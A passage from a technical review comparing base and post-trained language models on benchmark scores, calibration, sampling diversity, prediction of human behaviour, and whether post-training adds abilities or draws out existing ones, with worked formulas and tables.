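| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 / 84.8 | 83.3 / 85.8 | 42.7 / 30.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 51.7 / 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 63.0 / 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 70.1 |

The largest GSM8K gap, 32.67 points for Llama3-70B, shrank to 3.86 points when the prompt included eight examples. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models rely on prompting patterns more than on reasoning. But they treated base and tuned models differently, which could explain the whole GSM8K result.

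All the scores are pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 answers is right. For base models, the team started one answer from each of the 20 most likely first tokens, which produced varied answers. For tuned models, they sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05, which makes most of them nearly identical. This difference in variety can greatly affect the score. If a model's varied answers to a problem are right 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent answers is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, while 20 identical answers are no more likely to include a right one than a single answer is to be right.

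The answer format differed too. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, while base models could write freely and a small language model picked out their answers. The tuned scores suggest that something went wrong here. Without examples, Kimi-K2, which has a trillion weights, scored 67.6%, while a model with 0.6 billion weights scored 84.8%. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at school arithmetic, and Kimi-K2 reached 95.8% with examples.

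Munjal and colleagues tested how the choice of grading program affects scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points with one grader but by only 0.8 with another. One of the graders rejected a correct fraction because the model had written it with a different typesetting command.

The MedCalc result is harder to explain by formatting alone, because the base models still led in seven of eight comparisons when the prompt included one example. Sampling probably helped them here as well. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 93% on diagnosis questions, where the answer is usually a small whole number, so 20 varied guesses would often include it. The tables also seem to contain copying errors, since the one-example scores for the base version of Qwen3-0.6B match the no-example scores for the base version of Qwen3-8B in every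 category.

Munjal and colleagues left equal sampling for future work. Until someone does it, their results show that large base models can often reach a correct answer within 20 varied attempts, but not that tuning made the models worse at reasoning. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and tuned models on 94 tasks about population statistics and found that the tuned version did as well or better in every model family tested.

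### Weakening the tuning by degrees

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, looked at models in between the two. They took the difference between the tuned weights $W_I$ and the base weights $W_B$, and added back only a fraction λ of it:

$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda\,(W_I - W_B)$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the tuned one. This method, called partial adaptation, needs no further training. The experiments tested nine values of λ on 18 models, using few-shot prompts for 21 datasets that included trivia, reading comprehension and financial text.

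In 17 of the 18 cases, some mixture of the base and fully tuned models had a higher average than either model alone, and in the other case the base model had the highest. The gains were modest, and the largest was 2.5 points, for Llama-3 8B. When the base and fully tuned models were compared directly, each won nine cases.

The mixture that was best at few-shot tasks was worse than the fully tuned model at following instructions. It always had a lower win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. The drop was 16.6 points for Llama-2 70B but only 0.9 for Llama-3.3 70B.

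İrsoy and colleagues suggest that tuning may make models lose knowledge or become too wordy for tasks that need a short, exact answer. But their prompts were plain text without chat markers, which suits base models better. They also chose the best λ using the same tests on which they reported the gain, so some of the smallest gains may be noise. And averaging the weights of two related models can improve results for other reasons, so a better mixture does not prove that tuning erased anything. The trade-off with instruction following is clearer, because it appeared in every model for which they measured it.

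### Training on the test task

A comparison between two base models can be unfair if one was trained more on the type of task being tested. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. With the same amount of pre-training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. Around that time, developers began to report using instruction data in pre-training, or choosing data for its effect on benchmark scores.

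They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

A further experiment suggests that the test format is the main cause of newer models' lead on multiple-choice tests. On ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze scoring, newer models were no better than older ones. When the team rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. On MMLU, switching from lettered options to cloze scoring removed their lead. If the newer models had memorised the questions or knew more, they should have led in both formats.

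The GSM8K result is less clear because fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the format of the test. The fine-tuning may have given the older models skills that the newer ones already had.

This can change which model looks best. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 was well ahead of Llama 2, and Pythia was no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families improved with computation along much the same line. In November 2026, *Introducing Olmicro*, the Allen Institute for AI's announcement of new small base models, still cited Pythia's chance-level MMLU score as a sign of its age. The findings of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that Pythia scored so low largely because it was unfamiliar with lettered options.

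The same practice also affects claims that an ability appears suddenly at a certain size. The older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-weight model, but after training on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about the scale of the 410-million-weight model.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Comparing a base model with its tuned version raises all these problems, starting with the prompt. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used the same prompts for both kinds of model, but noted that this could be unfair to the tuned ones and retested 21 of them with their own templates. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), adding the chat template raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on a multiple-choice task from 84.5% to 91.0%, and on a version of the task with symbols from 33.5% to 80.5%.

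*ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, gave base models a few examples and tuned models none, because a base model might otherwise fail only because it misunderstood the format. This is reasonable, but it means that the base and tuned models differ in both training and prompt. A better design runs each model with and without the examples, in plain text and, if the base model can handle it, in the chat template. Researchers can then report the results for every combination and each model's best result.

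The other controls deal with sampling, scoring and practice:

| Possible bias | Control |
|---|---|
| One model gets more varied attempts | Use the same number of answers and the same sampling method for both |
| The grader rejects correct answers | Use the same extraction method for both, try a second grader, and read a sample of the rejected answers |
| The scoring method favours one model | Report both option scores and generated answers |
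| One model has practised the test format | Try cloze and lettered versions, or fine-tune both models on the same practice data |

Fine-tuning both models changes what the comparison measures, because the base model is then no longer a base model. The result shows what each model can do after the same fine-tuning, which is useful for choosing a starting point but less useful for describing how the base model behaves.

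Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. A base model and its tuned version share their pre-training data, so a leak there can help both, while a leak in the post-training data helps only the tuned model. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers publish no figures on how much their training data overlaps with test data, and outsiders cannot measure this without the training data. Researchers can use models with public training data, which they can check for leaks, or write new questions.

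## How do a base model's probabilities differ from those of its post-trained version?

A base model's probabilities usually match how often its answers are right more closely than those of its post-trained version do. Test scores can hide this difference. If two models' top answers are each right 55% of the time, the models get the same score, even if one gives its top answer 55% probability on every question and the other gives it 99%. Only the first model's probabilities help a user decide how far to trust it. Post-training tends to move probability onto fewer answers, which also makes repeated samples more alike and can make a model worse at predicting what people do.

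### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early example of post-training making calibration worse. On part of MMLU, OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D with how often those options were correct. The two matched closely for the pre-trained model and much less well after post-training.

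A model's confidence in an answer is easier to measure when the question has lettered options, because the whole answer is a single token. An open question can be answered in several wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with different probabilities, and none of those probabilities is the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning. They put five worked examples in the prompt, sample 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, and reduce each answer to a short standard form. For mathematics, a program usually extracts the final number, and for other questions another language model does the sorting. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Lyon and 5 mean Marseille, the model's semantic confidence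 is 70%, the share of the largest group. The samples estimate

$$c(x) = \max_k \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of writing the answer $z$ to the question $x$, and $B(z)$ is the group that $z$ belongs to. A model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with a confidence of 70%, the largest group is right on 70%, and likewise at every other level.

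The pre-training loss contains no term for meaning, so it is not obvious why a base model should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. Take the questions on which a model has 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. On these, multiply the probability of every answer in the largest group by 6/7, and that of every other answer by 4/3, so that the group's total falls to 60%. When the largest group is right, the loss rises by log(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss falls by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The average change is

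$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023$$

The gain is small, but it requires no new knowledge about any particular question, so a long training run whose only objective is to lower this loss should achieve it.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this argument. For any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss on them. They also proved that the adjustment takes little extra computation if the model can already estimate, at each point in its answer, how likely that answer is to end up in the largest group.

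The theory assumes, without proof, that pre-training finds every improvement that is easy to learn, though earlier proofs of a weaker statement support this. A further conjecture is that a model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be spread over the groups. A model can probably do this when asked for the capital of France, but probably not for a problem that it solves step by step, because the final answer depends on working it has not yet written. The theory does not predict calibration for models trained on rewards, since they are no longer minimising the same loss.

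Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion weights, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

| Model | Short answer or full sentence | Chain of thought, on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often overconfident | Underconfident on grade-school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

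"Underconfident" here means that the model's confidence is lower than its accuracy. When a base model works through a grade-school problem 50 times, the most common answer is almost always right, but it may account for only, say, 60% of the samples. The model's confidence is then 60%, while its accuracy is close to 100%.

Among base models that answered without reasoning first, larger or more accurate models were no better calibrated. To test the proposed mechanism, the team also trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of each model's final answers directly from the question. The more closely the add-on could match that spread, the better calibrated the model was. This is useful evidence because the add-on was trained without information about which answers were correct, but it comes from one model family and one set of problems.

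The theory predicts calibration only on questions whose correct answers match what the pre-training text would say, so a base model can be well calibrated on trivia and still be confident of a popular mistake. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that calibration could fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. OpenAI's report is consistent with this, since the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on that test than GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved it greatly.

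### Correcting the tuned model with its base

A developer who wants a helpful assistant with reliable confidence scores can use both models. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the tuned model answer a question, then runs the base model over the question and answer. The confidence score is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This version, BaseCal-ReEval, requires running a second model. Another version, BaseCal-Proj, needs less computation. It uses a trained linear map to convert the values that the tuned model computes just before its output layer into estimates of the base model's values, then feeds these estimates into the base model's output layer.

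To measure calibration error, Tan and colleagues sorted answers into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Tuned model | TriviaQA: own confidence | ReEval | Proj | SQuAD: own confidence | ReEval | Proj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
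| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 52.6 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 60.1 | 32.2 | 40.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 23.9 |

Across five datasets, ReEval reduced the error by an average of 42.90% compared with the best alternatives that need no labelled answers, and Proj reduced it by 35.32%. Errors on SQuAD remained large, whereas a standard correction that uses labelled answers brought them below 10 points for all three models.

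The score also mixes confidence in a fact with confidence in its wording. A base model may give a chatty phrase a low probability regardless of its content. Some of the improvement may come from this, because lower scores will reduce overconfidence even if they are no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose a single temperature for each tuned model to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the base model's on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Changing the temperature makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the order of the options.

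The two models often prefer different options, on a median of 28.9% of these questions. Giving the disagreements full weight in the fit can raise the temperature too far. An earlier method left them out, but Luo and colleagues weighted each one by how much support the tuned model's choice had from its own base model and from other base models. Over 12 tuned models, the average error was 5.1 points, compared with 6.7 for the earlier method. For Gemma 3 4B, the error fell from 50.4 points to 2.9. Since a single temperature per model removes so much of the error, much of the overconfidence on these questions must come from probabilities that are generally too extreme.

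### Sampling from a stated distribution

For some requests, a good model should vary its answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told models to produce an outcome with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They ran each request 200 times and compared the answers with the target using total variation distance:

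$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This is the share of the answers that would have to change to match the target. A model that always answers A has a distance of 0.30 from the 70/30 target. The other targets were a fair coin, an even choice among five numbers, and two uneven distributions over five options. The averages over all five were:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Increase, before rounding |
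|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

A model that always gave a single most probable option would average exactly 0.54, so the tuned Qwen model was hardly sampling.

The base models were also unreliable samplers. Jang and colleagues counted a distance above 0.20 as a failure, and all three base models failed on both uneven five-option targets. In one case tuning helped, reducing Llama's distance on the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02.

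To find out which part of training was responsible, the team tested OLMo 2 after each stage. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Further training does not always increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base as the tuned Qwen model and then trained on trillions more tokens without instructions, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than that base model's.

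They also mixed weights as İrsoy and colleagues did, adding varying amounts of the difference between tuned and base weights to the base model while keeping the prompt the same. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference. This is strong evidence that the change in weights causes much of the narrowing. The tuned model scored higher in the main comparison, at 0.54 rather than 0.459, so a difference in prompts may account for some of the gap there.

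Tuned models can still describe distributions they fail to sample from. The average distance for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.52 when Jang and colleagues asked it for one answer at a time, but 0.03 when they asked it to write out the probabilities. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

Raising the temperature is not a practical fix. For some targets, the log-probabilities of the top two options differed by more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

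### Randomness, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested whether this loss of variety matters in practice. They compared the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion weights to four tuned versions of each, one of which had received only supervised fine-tuning.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all the tuned models tested strongly favored 7. The base models' answers were spread much more evenly, though 7 was still the most common. Tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias toward 7, which people also have.

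The researchers then asked the models for ten random numbers in a row. Some of the tuned 70B models now used the 11 possible numbers more evenly overall than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, which was also the most common count in the base model's sequences. For every tuned model, the most common count was zero.

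In games such as rock-paper-scissors, being predictable has a cost. West and Potts had the models play against a program that could look up their probabilities for the next move and choose the best reply. They also tested a hiding game, in which the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| 70B model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding game |
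|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Full Tulu 3 post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own post-training | −50.1 | −38.0 |

All the tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

In the poetry experiment, which was smaller, people compared four-line poems on four topics, with five poems per topic from the base model and five from each of two tuned models. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but it never wrote the most pleasant one and wrote the best-liked one only once. Its poems also had the lowest median rank for preference. People's preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). This could explain why preference training favours pleasant poems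 over original ones, although with four topics the result is only suggestive. Strange or clumsy poems can also seem original, so ranking highest for originality doesn't necessarily mean a poem is good.

### Predicting what people do

Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments, where too little variety in the answers distorts the results. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary respondents and had it answer each opinion question 50 times as each respondent. For 57% of respondent-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same.

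Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of base and tuned models as predictors of human behaviour in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments from 208,021 participants, with almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything the participant was shown, and each response, in order. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string such as "seaplane" was an English word and another if it was not. The model processes the transcript and assigns a probability to each response the participant made. Its score is the average negative log-probability of those responses, as in the pre-training loss, so lower is better.

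The team tested Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models, and the base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison. They measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average gap was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so these gaps are consistent but very small.

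In the Qwen family, the gaps grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people. The gaps were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's reasoning errors from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

Tuned models might score worse because their probabilities are too extreme. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that predicts 60/40 has an average loss of 0.67, and one that predicts 95/5 has a loss of 1.23, although both give A the higher probability. If greater certainty were the whole explanation, tuned models would identify the most likely response as accurately as base models do. Binz and colleagues found that they were less accurate in experiments with a fixed set of choices. So post-training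 must sometimes change which response the model rates most likely, though extreme probabilities may still account for part of the gap.

The prompt format is unlikely to explain the result. The main comparison used plain text for every model, and the tuned models did even worse with their own chat templates.

### Where tuned models predict people better

The advantage of base models depends on the task. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in games played over several rounds, such as bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. They measured how strongly each model's probabilities correlated with what people chose. They left out comparisons in which either model gave the allowed choices less than 80% of its probability on average, or in which neither predicted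 people well. Of the rest, the base model had the higher correlation in 213 and the tuned model in 22. The base model still had the higher correlation about five times as often as the tuned model when both had the same plain-text prompt, and also when both had the chat template.

The result was reversed for games played only once, with 57 wins for tuned models and 14 for base models. Tuned models also won 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Even in the bargaining games, they won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

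Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how people should act from how they do act. In a simple game with no history, people's choices are fairly close to the textbook solution, and so are the tuned models' predictions. Over several rounds, people bluff, hold grudges and return favours, and base models predict this behaviour better. The tuned models' advantage in simple games also counts against the idea that tuning simply damages the model, since general damage would have made it worse at everything.

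Binz and colleagues, however, found an advantage for base models in every area they tested, including risky choices. Differences between the measures could explain some of the disagreement. A correlation doesn't change if a model exaggerates all its probabilities in proportion, whereas overconfidence lowers a log-probability score. The transcripts Binz and colleagues used also include the participant's earlier responses, so many predictions resemble the later rounds of a game more than the first.

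### How a reward changes the probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the probabilities $p(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for the answer $y$, the second sum measures the distance from the starting model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

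$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

So the ideal result of training is the starting model with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that this has the same form as updating a prior belief on evidence, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that maximising the reward without the KL penalty makes the distribution collapse.

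Take three possible answers and β = 0.5:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 4.71, and dividing by this total gives the last column. A was 2.5 times as likely as C and is now more than 18 times as likely. Perplexity, the effective number of equally likely choices, falls from 2.8 to 1.9. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, A would get 99.6%.

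This also shows how tuning can worsen calibration. Suppose the base model's 50% for A was well calibrated and the judges rewarded A for its confident tone. The tuned model would give A 78%, although A is no more likely to be correct.

A reward does not always narrow the distribution. If the rewards in the example were reversed, so that C got 1 and A got 0, the new probabilities would be about 0.18 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.53 for C. They would be nearly as spread out as before, but C would become the most likely answer. A change like this is compatible with the lower accuracy that Binz and colleagues found, which extra certainty alone can't explain. Shapira and colleagues use the same formula to explain their results, suggesting that judges disapprove of retaliation and bluffing and that training therefore makes both behaviors less likely. They did not measure rewards, so this remains a hypothesis.

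The preference for 7 is harder to explain this way. If judges liked every random number equally, the formula would leave the base model's fairly even spread unchanged. Either the rewards favoured some numbers, or the model learned from other requests to settle on one answer and did the same here. The formula describes the ideal result of training, which a real run may not reach.

The formula doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no reward. Yet SFT accounted for 0.085 of the 0.206 rise in OLMo 2's distance from the target distributions. The tuned Mistral model, which its developers say had only SFT, was more than twice as far from them as its base model. Reinforcement learning often starts from a model that has already been through SFT, so some of the narrowing may have happened before any reward is applied.

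The evidence on whether SFT harms calibration is mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three models from one Mistral family and found that the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO. Their theory allows for good calibration after SFT, because SFT minimises the same kind of loss as pre-training. But Tan and colleagues, who used average token probabilities instead of groups of answers, found that every post-training stage they tested made OLMo 2's calibration worse.

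The SFT data may explain the narrowing. Next-token training makes a model match the spread of answers in its data, and SFT data often contain one polished response to each request, in many cases written by another post-trained model. If those responses vary little, the new model's responses will too. If this is right, different data should have a different effect, and one result from Binz and colleagues supports that. They found that fine-tuning on people's choices in psychology experiments made their model, Centaur, better at predicting people, with an average d of 0.28 on tasks it had not trained on.

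## Does post-training add abilities or draw out existing ones?

In published experiments, post-training mostly gets a model to do reliably what its base model already did occasionally. The evidence is good for instruction following and for short runs of reinforcement learning on mathematics, but weaker for hard problems, long training runs and tasks with many steps. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions does seem to add abilities.

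### What "able" means

On one view, pre-training creates a model's abilities, and post-training only changes how often the model uses them, which researchers call eliciting an ability. On the opposing view, post-training can also create abilities, so that the finished model solves problems its base model could not. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out that the answer affects how developers should spend their money. If the base model limits what the finished model can do, better pre-training data will help most. If it doesn't, better reinforcement learning may be worth more.

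The two views make different predictions only if "could not" has a definite meaning. A network gives every token some probability, however small, so a base model could in principle write any proof, as could a program that picks tokens at random. A useful test therefore needs a limit on tries, such as 256 per problem. A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries can produce a solution, though not reliably, while one that would need a billion tries lacks the ability for any practical purpose. There is no natural cut-off between these cases, and some of the disagreement is about where to put it.

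### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement of the elicitation view is the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA* (2023), where "alignment" means training a model to act as an assistant. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which of the formats it already knows it should use when talking to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The LIMA team collected 1,000 examples, mostly from question-and-answer forums and their own writing. The requests varied widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on these examples alone gave strong results.

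*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a way to make a base model act as an assistant without further training. The method, URIAL, puts general instructions and as few as three worked examples in the model's prompt, and uses the same examples for every request. With strong base models such as Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, URIAL scored higher than versions of those models tuned with SFT, or with SFT and RLHF.

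These results show that a small amount of training data can have a large effect, but the hypothesis is broader than that. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such experiments achieve alignment only to a certain degree and do not measure how much of what alignment teaches is superficial. A model tuned on 1,000 examples may chat well and still lack something that a model gains from two million.

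The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* points out that supporters have relied on three different kinds of evidence: how few examples a model needs, how few of its weights have to change, and whether a prompt alone is enough. Nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so critics could attack a claim that supporters were not making. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. This kind of measure gives the amount of information someone must add to a base model to reach a given score on a given task. Prompts, examples and weight changes can then be compared on the same scale, and the result can differ from task to task.

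### Following instructions without instruction tuning

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the usual training a model can do without. They fine-tuned two base models on only the responses from the LIMA examples, a method called response tuning. This trains a model to write helpful answers but not to match an answer to a request.

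They also fine-tuned models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title. A language model then judged each model's answers to ordinary requests against those of the same base model fine-tuned normally on LIMA. A 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
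| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for the Llama model tuned on poems, but its detailed results assign that figure to mathematics.

Response tuning works because the base models could already match responses to requests. Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of requests with good responses and checked whether a model gave a request's own response a higher probability than the other one. The base Llama model did so 80.4% of the time, and the normally tuned one 77.4%. But the base model gives every proper response too low a probability. For example, after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it might give a tiramisu recipe a probability of one in a million, a reply about tax law one in a billion, and a further line of requests one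 in ten. Training on responses makes all responses more likely, and the recipe then becomes the most likely of the three because it was already more likely than the tax reply.

The results of tuning on narrow tasks are more surprising, because poems are bad answers to most requests. When asked how US states got their names, the model tuned on poems gave an ordinary prose explanation. The mathematics model also answered general questions normally, but tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in its training data did. Only the chess models stuck to their task, answering nearly every request with a list of moves.

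Earlier work had found that a base model would itself have picked 77.7% of the tokens in a good response. As Hewitt and colleagues note, this doesn't show that the rest are easy. A weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and finding the other 5% could still be very hard. So they tried to write the difference down by hand. For each possible next token $w$ after the text $x$, they multiplied the base model's probability by a factor from a few fixed rules:

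$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes the end of the response more likely as it gets longer. Another penalises tokens that have already appeared. The last changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example lowering "I" and "We", with which the base model often began a mistaken refusal. With these rules and no training, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule reduced this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

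An, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, also found that models trained only on responses could answer a wide range of instructions. These models even learned to reject unsafe requests, so they must have recognised such requests without seeing any examples of them in fine-tuning.

This is strong evidence that models have the basic ability to answer requests before post-training. That ability is unlikely to come only from instruction data hidden in pre-training, because OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any and the two models had similar results. But winning 43% of the time against a 7-billion-weight model tuned on about a thousand examples is far from matching a modern assistant. The judge also assessed helpfulness, and a model can help with everyday requests without being able to solve hard problems.

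### Counting tries with pass@k

For reasoning, researchers usually compare base and trained models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99%. On an ordinary benchmark with one try per problem, the model would seem barely able to solve it.

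Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so evaluators sample $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k of these answers would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose 3 answers, and 56 of them include no correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting 2/10 into the earlier formula would give 49%, and that formula's estimates are too low on average.

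A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, and this average can reverse the ranking of two models. Take an invented benchmark of 100 problems:

| Model | Chance per try | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% on every problem | 2% | 99% |
| Trained | 100% on 60 problems, 0% on 40 | 60% | 60% |

The base model can produce solutions to 40 problems that the trained model never solves, although almost everyone would rather use the trained model.

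### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They gave both versions the same prompt without examples and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with few tries, but over tens or hundreds of tries the starting models generally caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries.

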